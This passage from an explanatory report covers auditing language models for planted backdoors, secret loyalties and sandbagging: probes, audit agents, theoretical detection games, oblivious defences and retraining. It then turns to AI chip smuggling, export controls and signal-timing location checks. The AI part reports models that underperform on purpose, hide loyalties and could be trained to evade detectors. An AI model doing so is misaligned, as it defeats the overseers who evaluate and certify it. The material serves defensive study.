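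All 56 models had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, so *AuditBench* measures how well an auditor finds a problem that is always present. It does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, which an auditor also needs to know to certify models.

### Reading a model's activations

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every input. Some researchers look for planted behaviour there with a linear probe, which turns the activations into a single score:

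score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The researcher collects activations from two sets of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and chooses w and b so that the two sets get different scores. If a new input scores above some threshold, the probe flags it.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that simple probes could detect the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. Lamerton and Roger cite this result as a reason to look for secret loyalties with methods that examine a model's internals, but they note that it is unsettled whether the result holds for deceptive models that have been through adversarial training. A probe also scores one input at a time. A company can use it to catch its model misbehaving on the current request, but someone testing the model beforehand still has to find a request that triggers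 the behaviour.

A further difficulty is that testers have no labelled examples of behaviour that someone else planted, whereas the TrojAI testers knew their triggers. Taylor's blue team instead used probes for deception in general. These correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had planted in sound models. The blue team found the scores hard to interpret and gave them little weight, though relying on them would have improved its predictions somewhat.

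Even this mixed result may overstate how well such detectors work, because the rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat them. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of training is possible, and a real attacker would be free to use it.

The agent in *AuditBench* gained little from looking inside the models either. Tools for doing this helped on the easier models, but on those trained more strongly against confessing, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. One tool pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. It reduced the agent's overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because models often reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated those instead.

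### The detection game

These tools might fail only because they are new. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked what a defender could achieve in principle. They treat a model as a function that answers yes or no to each input, and describe a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed, and a sound function f from a known class of functions F.
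2. An input x* is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer to x* and may differ from f on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50 per cent chance, and has to say which.

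In symbols, the attacker's constraint is

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The defender can inspect the whole function but has to judge only one input, as a monitor on a deployed model would. This is easier than certifying the model for every input.

The trigger is random because the defender would otherwise have no chance. Suppose that every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that says yes to x* and an f* that says yes to some other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single yes and an input that the function answers with no, so nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the sound one.

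If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best possible chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender almost always wins if the VC dimension times ε is close to zero.

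The defender wins by learning a replacement from the suspect function's own outputs. The defender collects outputs for about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs, few enough that the chance of including a corrupted one is at most one in five. It uses them to predict the output for the suspicious input, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender raises an alarm. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 outputs, and the chance of a mistake would provably be at most about 1.5 per cent.

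This guarantee is of little use for a large language model. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only attacks that alter a tiny fraction of a billionth of the model's answers, or little more. The general strategy also takes exponential time, so it soon becomes too slow to run as the inputs get longer.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered defenders with realistic computing power. They proved that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, its backdoors can also be detected efficiently, provided ε is small enough. For some classes, detection is even easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each branch ends in an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion reaches the end of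 a given branch with 30 questions. An attacker who may change very few answers has to change one at the end of a long branch, so the defender can check the length of the branch an input takes. In a tree with 1,000 branches, a check that flags branches of 30 questions or more would flag fewer than one ordinary input in a million.

That defence examines how the function reached its answer, as probes are also meant to do. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for other kinds of model but have few examples so far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, even one with full access to the model. A general test for whether a model is clean is therefore out of reach, but tests for particular kinds of model or attack are still possible.

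### Does the limit apply to poisoned data?

The impossibility result assumes that the attacker can choose the function the model computes. A dishonest developer or a supplier who uploads a finished model can do this, but someone who slips documents into a web crawl cannot, because the developer's training sets the weights.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of backdoor used in their proof. They were writing about models that might learn to deceive during training without any attacker, but much of their reasoning also applies to an outsider who controls only some of the data. They add that the developer can examine the whole training process, including the dataset, and that this may reveal a trigger that the weights alone would not. For example, the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contained the trigger next to the response.

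There are two reasons for caution. Trained networks are already hard to interpret, and Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that training could obscure a backdoor in this informal sense. Having the dataset also helps only if a search can find the cause in it, and the poisoned answers in *Phantom Transfer* looked like harmless short replies. So the theory neither shows that backdoors planted through data alone are undetectable nor provides a way to detect them.

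### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. They borrow the method from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers on a scale that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers in a random 15 per cent of cases. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of the two results:

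(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with many different values of u and takes the most common result, that result will almost certainly be correct, even though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the right answer is a linear function of the inputs, as when a bill is a fixed charge plus a price for each item. The user wants the answer for an input x*, where there may be a backdoor. The method picks two random inputs, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*, and asks the model about those. If their distances from x* are r and r′, the answer at x* is

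y* = (r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′)) / (r′ − r)

The method extends the line through the model's two answers back to x*. The user never asks the model about x* itself, so the backdoor has no effect. Each of the two inputs the user does ask about is, taken alone, as random as an ordinary input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs will usually have left both untouched. Repeating the process and taking the median handles the cases where either input was corrupted. This guarantees that the user will get essentially the same answer whether or not the model had a backdoor.

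The guarantee holds under two conditions. First, the model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the user can check on a modest random sample. Second, the true answers must follow a simple pattern of a known type, and the attacker must have no control over them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove such guarantees for answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials or functions in a class that includes small decision trees. They also prove that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the true answers.

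Even for polynomials, the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers. For a polynomial of degree three with 100 input variables, the bound in the proof allows errors to grow by a factor of more than 10^14. Some growth is unavoidable when the method relies on the model's answers alone. Language is much further from meeting the method's conditions, because nobody has a simple formula for the right reply to a prompt and most prompts have many acceptable replies. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data has a structure that would make the method work.

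### Retraining a language model

Developers can try to remove a backdoor from a language model by training it further on clean examples. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct worked example from a test was enough to restore both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The training removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it, because it sometimes raised the scores of sound models too. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell sandbagging models from sound ones, so Taylor and colleagues recommend the training as a routine precaution.

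The example had to come from the test in question. Training on other tests, or training the models to stop refusing requests, did not reliably remove the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models, which a password could unlock, may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons.

An evaluator knows which test matters and what the right answers are. A company that has downloaded a model with a secret loyalty doesn't know in what circumstances the model will act on that loyalty or whom it serves, so it can't write training examples aimed at the behaviour. It can still retrain the model on its own ordinary data. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, such training weakened the backdoors but did not remove them, and in one model it had much less effect when the supplier had designed the backdoor to survive retraining.

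Zhan and colleagues could measure what was left of the backdoor because they had planted it and knew the trigger. A customer who retrains a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, and can only check the result with the same scanners and audits that might already have missed the backdoor.

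## Why do governments want to know where AI chips are?

After an AI chip is sold, neither the seller nor the government that allowed the sale can routinely find out where it is. Nvidia offers data centres tracking software, but *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Because a chip is a physical object, its location should still be easier to establish than whether a model has a backdoor, which even someone who holds all of the model's weights may be unable to tell.

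The United States has the most immediate reason, which is to enforce its export controls. These forbid companies to sell the most capable AI chips to certain countries without a licence, but they achieve little if a buyer elsewhere can secretly send the chips on to those countries. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An international agreement to limit AI training would give governments a second reason, because compute accounting depends on a complete count of each country's chips.

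### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. The rules on sales to China vary by chip. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider licences for some chips case by case, where they previously presumed they would refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among these chips. Sales to China of Nvidia's A100, H100 and newer Blackwell chips are still banned.

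The export rules depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, describe guidance from May 2026 in which BIS says that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company is located. A verifier who knows a chip's location therefore still has to check it against the licence and the owner, since an H200 may be in Shanghai lawfully and a Blackwell chip may be in Kuala Lumpur in breach of the rules.

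### How diversion works

Chinese AI companies have good reason to want the restricted chips. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), say that these chips perform better, are easier to obtain and have more mature software than the chips Chinese companies can buy legally. Developers used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025.

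Smugglers usually resell through a third country. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The original seller can show a sale to a permitted country and documents naming a permitted user.

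Transformer calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained" and says this makes a crackdown almost impossible. Inspectors who do visit can also be deceived. In one US case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels to hide where the real servers had gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. An inspector who only counts cabinets and reads labels might not notice a missing chip.

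### Convictions, charges and trade records

The firmest evidence of chip diversion is a guilty plea by Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that they admitted smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they used falsified shipping records to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the money came by wire transfer from China.

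In a much larger case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting servers to China. The charges have not been proven. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million were shipped to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Press reports often give the amount as $2.5 billion, but Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* explains that this is what an intermediary company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. A week after the indictment, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to do more against smuggling. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case had given the bill new urgency.

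In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. They allege that he sent the servers to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents about who would use them. Authorities in Taiwan have accused nine people of arranging the unauthorised export of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The paperwork listed Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers reached China. None of these accusations has led to a conviction.

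Trade records provide evidence, independent of prosecutors, that restricted chips reach China. C4ADS, a US non-profit funded mostly by the government, searched these records for its September 2026 report, *Covert Compute*. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that it believes passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, possibly for legitimate testing at chip-testing plants there. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as one item in a large contract with several suppliers.

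The C4ADS total is small partly because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it includes only chips that the records name explicitly. If a smuggler wrote "computer parts" on the form, the shipment would not be counted. It is also not certain that all the counted shipments were diverted, since C4ADS inferred this from routes, dates and declared values.

### Estimates of the total

Estimates of all smuggling are far higher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, according to Expansión. For 2026, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, used a figure of 276,000, which it calculated by assuming that smugglers would obtain 4 per cent of the chips US companies planned to produce.

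Isabel Juniewicz estimated for Epoch AI, a research organisation, that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought a total of 660,000 H100s' worth of computing power into China, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide, Diario TI explains, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected or how much of the hardware in suspected cases reached China. Tim Fernholz gives Epoch's estimate as about two million chips in 2024 and 2025 alone in his TechCrunch article *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. The two figures agree only if the average smuggled chip had about a third of an H100's power, roughly that of the older A100.

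SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that China has obtained restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, but does not say how many chips that is. Tom's Hardware calculates that it could be 1.5 million Blackwell B200 chips. Those would have the computing power of about 3.4 million H100s. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the computing power available to China, including what it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100s. Either one of the estimates is far off, or the 1.5 gigawatts includes more than the chips. ChinaTalk claims its figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

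The chips in the court cases make up a small part of any of these totals. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to universities and institutes cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the Hao Global case involved some 5,300 chips, less than 1 per cent of Juniewicz's central estimate. Adding the March and October 2026 cases in the United States brings the number to about 32,000, or 5 per cent, if every allegation is true. Either the authorities have caught only a small fraction of the smuggling or the estimates are too high. A reliable count of chips by location would show which is true.

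### Nvidia's account

The Hao Global plea is evidence that AI chips have been diverted, though it doesn't show that diversion is common. It contradicts Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said in 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

Huang later defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and the US and Singaporean governments have investigated it for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang said Nvidia had studied where Megaspeed's chips were and "counted every one". Fernholz writes that Bloomberg has since linked the smuggling of banned chips to a Shanghai data centre with a company that has ties to a Megaspeed executive.

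The $4.6 billion is the value of what Megaspeed bought, and nobody has shown publicly how much of it, if any, went to China. Nvidia's count would be useful evidence if Nvidia published the method and results, but the company has a commercial interest in the answer. A count also covers only the day someone made it. Even a perfect record of where Megaspeed's chips were wouldn't show who had been using them. That matters because Fernholz describes Megaspeed as central to the business of supplying Chinese firms with computing power from abroad.

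### Using a chip from another country

A customer in China can use a chip over the internet while it sits in the Malaysian data centre named on its licence. A location check would correctly report that the chip was in Malaysia. Cloud companies have long rented out computing power this way. For nearly twenty years they operated on the understanding that this was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user.

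Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Epoch estimates that Malaysia alone imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

Remote use also makes evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of models from Chinese developers including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and found traces that he attributes to training on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the traces don't show where the chips were, and Fernholz points out that the developers may have used an offshore data centre without breaking export law. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told him that it made no sense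 to deny Chinese companies chips at home but let them use the same chips in Malaysia.

### The remote-access rule

The US government moved to restrict this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls.

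Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The rule defines the threshold in units of total processing performance (TPP):

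TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × number of bits in each operand

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and the threshold is 12 million for all the chips such companies can use, so 758 H100s exceed it. For 16-bit calculations, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. A developer that achieved 40 per cent of that would need a little over a year for a training run of 10^25 operations, the size in Shavit's inspection example. The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent more in total from several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on chips that are not linked.

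The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts providing this much computing power to a restricted company after the original export needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from that provision if the exporter files reports. According to the National Law Review, the remote-access rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

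Lawyers doubt parts of the legal basis for the remote access rule. BIS says a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rental arrangements, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that position contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule.

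To comply, a chip supplier has to collect the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. A customer can still hide its owners behind shell companies, as smugglers already do. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so an operator may have to establish what a customer is computing as well as who it is. Location checks could help confirm how many chips a data centre holds, and therefore the most computing power it could be renting out, but information about the customers and their work would have to come from the operator's records.

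## How can the travel time of a signal show where a chip is?

An export licence for AI chips might name a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. To check whether the chips are still there, an official could visit or try to get evidence of their location from the chips over a network. The owner controls the building, the cables and the computers around the chips, so the evidence has to be reliable even if the owner tries to deceive the official.

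### Why satellite positioning is not the favoured method

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals sent by several satellites. In good conditions it is accurate to about 3 metres, which no method based on internet delays can match. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, explains why GPS is poorly suited to AI chips. The receiver needs a clear path to the satellites, but data centres are full of metal and radio interference. Ordinary GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a receiver cannot tell a satellite from a nearby transmitter that imitates one. One research team developed such an attack for about $200. Another, from the University of Texas at Austin, steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. A smuggler could likewise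 use false signals to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor.

Some receivers can resist false signals, but they usually need extra antennas or motion sensors, and AI chips have little room for either. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. An undated memo on how to put location checks into practice, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals for data centres near borders, whose owners would have to install antennas. But IAPS notes that an attacker may be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, even if they are encrypted.

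Locating a chip by its internet address or nearby phone masts has a similar weakness, because both methods rely on information the chip reports, which its owner can fake. If a trusted server instead times a message to the chip and back, the owner can interfere with the message but cannot make it travel faster than light.

### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based or latency-based verification, uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A single measurement has three steps:

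1. The landmark server generates a random number it has never used before, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise, the owner could collect signed replies in advance, store them on a computer near the landmark server and answer from there while the chip was in another country. The signature ties the reply to one chip, provided the key has stayed secret.

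The landmark server uses its own clock because the owner could tamper with the chip's. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus describes another risk of having the chip do the timing. Inside a private data centre, an owner can set up fake versions of the servers the chip is trying to reach. The chip would then measure a delay of a few milliseconds wherever it was. Best proposes authenticating the servers' messages too.

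The round-trip time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark server:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2

The round-trip time is divided by two because it includes both the message's trip out and the reply's trip back. The limit holds even if the two take different routes, since neither route can be shorter than a straight line. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 150 km to the maximum distance in a vacuum, or 100 km in fibre.

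The fibre speed gives a tighter limit, but it is safe only if the messages travel by fibre. Radio and laser links, including those between satellites, carry messages at close to the vacuum speed. IAPS thinks that cheating with such links would take a lot of effort, partly because switching a message from cable to radio and back adds delay. It bases its examples on the fibre speed and keeps the vacuum speed as a fallback in case such cheating becomes a serious problem.

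A cautious verifier should use the vacuum speed from the start, because no equipment can send a signal faster. However, more owners will then fail the check even though they are honest. IAPS tried the vacuum speed on real timing data and roughly estimated that the system might fail to confirm a nearby chip's location more than half the time. The rate would depend heavily on where the landmark servers were.

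### A chip said to be in Johor

Suppose that a landmark server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip said to be in Johor and gets a valid reply after 2 milliseconds. At the vacuum speed, the chip can be at most

300 × 2 / 2 = 300 km

from the server. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip was not in China when it replied. The measurement does not show that the chip was in Malaysia, because a circle of 300 km around the server also takes in Singapore itself and part of Indonesia. It shows even less about whether the chip was in the data centre named on the licence.

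Now suppose the reply takes 25 milliseconds. The limit is 3,750 km, which includes Hainan, Hong Kong and much of southern China. Even at the fibre speed, the limit would be 2,500 km, which still includes Hainan. But the reply doesn't show whether the chip is in China or Johor, because a chip in Johor could also take that long to reply. Its internet provider may send traffic by a roundabout route, the network may be busy, or the owner may be holding back each reply.

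An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light could make the trip. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. In this example, any reply within about 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan. An honest owner in Johor has more than 10 milliseconds to spare, while a smuggler in Hainan can't meet the limit if the chip itself must sign the challenge.

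IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit. If a chip takes longer to reply, the verifier treats its location as unconfirmed and investigates. A sudden change in the reply time could also be a reason to investigate. If a chip has replied in 2 milliseconds for a year and then starts taking 25, its owner may have moved it, though the internet provider may also have changed the route. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that if a reply is so slow that the chip could be almost anywhere on Earth, the delay may itself be a sign of tampering.

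### Why honest replies are slow

Each millisecond of delay that the verifier cannot account for adds 150 km to the limit on the chip's distance at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 100 km at its speed in fibre. The delay comes from the route, network traffic and the chip's processing.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, because its path depends on where cables run and which companies have agreed to carry each other's data. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. IAPS also reports a far worse case, an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai. That is slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a round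 trip of 356 milliseconds would allow a distance greater than the Earth's circumference.

Congestion adds delay when messages queue at busy points in the network. Unlike the length of the route, congestion can change from one second to the next.

The chip also needs time to sign the challenge. According to the implementation memo, most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so their server's main processor has to relay the messages, which adds a little more delay. The timed part must be much simpler than the attestation routines that cloud customers use today. The *Confidential compute attestation guide* from the cloud company io.net gives 30 to 60 seconds as the normal time for a full check of an Nvidia GPU. That includes the time needed to contact Nvidia's servers as well as the signing, but even one second of delay would allow the chip to be 150,000 km away.

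A verifier could subtract a fixed amount of time for signing, but no more than the fastest possible signature takes. If it subtracted 1 millisecond and the owner found a way to sign in 0.2 milliseconds, the calculated limit could be 120 km too small. Cryptographers have another solution, called distance bounding. Before the timing starts, the chip commits to a secret number. When the challenge arrives, the chip immediately sends back a simple combination of the challenge and the secret, and it signs a record of the exchange afterwards. The time taken to sign then doesn't affect the measurement.

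### Taking the fastest of many replies

Repeating the measurement removes much of the effect of congestion. Suppose that the Singapore server sends 20 challenges and the replies take between 2 and 9 milliseconds, with an average of 5. The verifier should use the fastest valid reply, because the 2-millisecond reply proves that the chip is within 300 km, however slow the other replies are. Using the average would raise the limit to 750 km.

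The implementation memo takes its figure of twenty repetitions from earlier research. It also recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, since a network fault can slow every reply for a while. Repetition cannot help with constant delays. If a provider always sends traffic between Johor and Singapore through Hong Kong, even the fastest of a thousand replies will be slow. The owner would then need a better connection, or the verifier would need a landmark server that the chip can reach more directly.

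### Combining several landmark servers

Each landmark server's measurement shows that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around that server. If several servers measure the same chip, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, which may be a much smaller area than any one circle. Using several servers helps when no single reply is fast enough to rule out every forbidden country, or when the verifier wants to check a more precise claim.

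The overlap can still be large, so many systems estimate the chip's most likely location instead. They first convert each delay into a probable distance. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which is about locating cloud servers, describes an early method in which landmark servers ping one another and fit a straight line to the results. Because the verifier knows how far apart the servers are, the line shows how distance typically relates to delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a later step, in which Kohls and Diaz use an optimisation algorithm to find the location that best fits the estimated distances.

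Calibration makes the estimates more precise, but it gives up the physical guarantee. The implementation memo proposes a curve that gives the maximum likely distance for each delay, drawn so that about 95 per cent of the landmark servers' measurements fall below it. Suppose that this curve gives 700 km for a 10-millisecond round trip. Even if everyone is honest, about one measurement in 20 will come from farther away than the curve allows. Light in a direct fibre cable can travel 1,000 km and back in 10 milliseconds, so a dishonest owner with a good private line could keep the chip well beyond 700 km.

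Such lines are easy to get. Dark fibre is spare capacity in existing cables. A customer can lease it for private use and avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that it costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Linking Gdansk in Poland to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory about 100 km away, would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Researchers studying delay-based location have mostly assumed that nobody would do this, and IAPS found no calculations of how far it could shift a location estimate. A circle calculated with the speed of light in a vacuum is safe from this attack, because signals in private fibre still travel more slowly than that.

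Systems that estimate the most likely location are also vulnerable to added delay. An owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmark servers more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in 2010 that moved an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. This method doesn't work on overlapping circles, because added delay only makes some circles larger, and the chip's true location stays inside all of them. A verifier who suspects cheating should therefore base any ruling on the circles and use estimates of the most likely location only to decide what to investigate.

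Both methods depend on trustworthy landmark servers. A server that reports false times, or is not where the verifier thinks it is, can produce a circle that excludes the chip's true location. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. If the verifier uses more servers than necessary, it can discard a measurement that conflicts with all the others.

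### Where the landmark servers have to be

To rule out a forbidden country, a landmark server must be close enough to the chip to get a fast reply and far enough from the forbidden country for the limit to exclude it. Let B be the distance in kilometres from the server to the nearest forbidden territory. At the vacuum speed, only a reply that takes less than B/150 milliseconds rules that territory out. Let C be the distance from the server to an honest owner's chip, and t the total delay in milliseconds from signing, congestion and other causes. Over a perfectly direct fibre cable, the reply takes C/100 + t milliseconds. The chip will pass the check if

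C/100 + t < B/150

which is the same as

C < 2B/3 − 100t

For the server in Singapore, B is about 2,000 km. If t is 1 millisecond, the server can clear chips up to about 1,230 km away. Real cables do not run straight, but even if they were twice as long as the straight-line distance, the server could clear chips up to about 620 km away, well past Johor and Kuala Lumpur. The landmark server therefore does not have to be in the same country as the chip.

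Hanoi is much harder, because it is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. A reply to a landmark server there would have to arrive in less than 0.87 milliseconds. If t were half a millisecond, the server could clear chips up to about 37 km away. If t were 1 millisecond, it could not clear any chip, even one in the same building. C4ADS believes that some of the diverted shipments in its trade records passed through Vietnam, so location checks that worked there would be useful.

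An example from IAPS shows how much a badly placed server matters. It uses real timing data for a hypothetical chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark server is in Osaka. A one-way trip takes 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 933 km at the fibre speed, so IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. For a chip in Shanghai, the one-way trip takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 km, so the verifier cannot rule out China. But a cautious verifier would use the vacuum speed, which raises the limit for the Tokyo chip to 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier could not clear the honest chip unless it added a landmark server in or near Tokyo.

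IAPS proposes several landmark servers each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, where most data centres are far from any restricted country. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, it suggests a server for each major city or subregion. The implementation memo lists Taiwan and South Korea as needing particularly dense coverage.

A landmark server inside China would be of limited use. A fast reply to a server in Shanghai would prove that a chip was nearby, but the owner could delay the reply, and a slow reply would not show that the chip was outside China. IAPS also warns that the Chinese authorities could get physical access to the server and tamper with it.

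### Measured accuracy

Researchers have been locating ordinary internet computers by delay for more than 20 years. IAPS gives a typical precision of 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method, and cites 2023 work with a median error of less than 10 km in areas with many well-placed landmark servers. The implementation memo cites an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers, and similar precision in the United States with 450. A regulator needs to know more than the median error, because half of the errors are larger and a few very large ones could lead to false accusations. IAPS notes that most of this research did not consider anyone trying to hide a computer's location.

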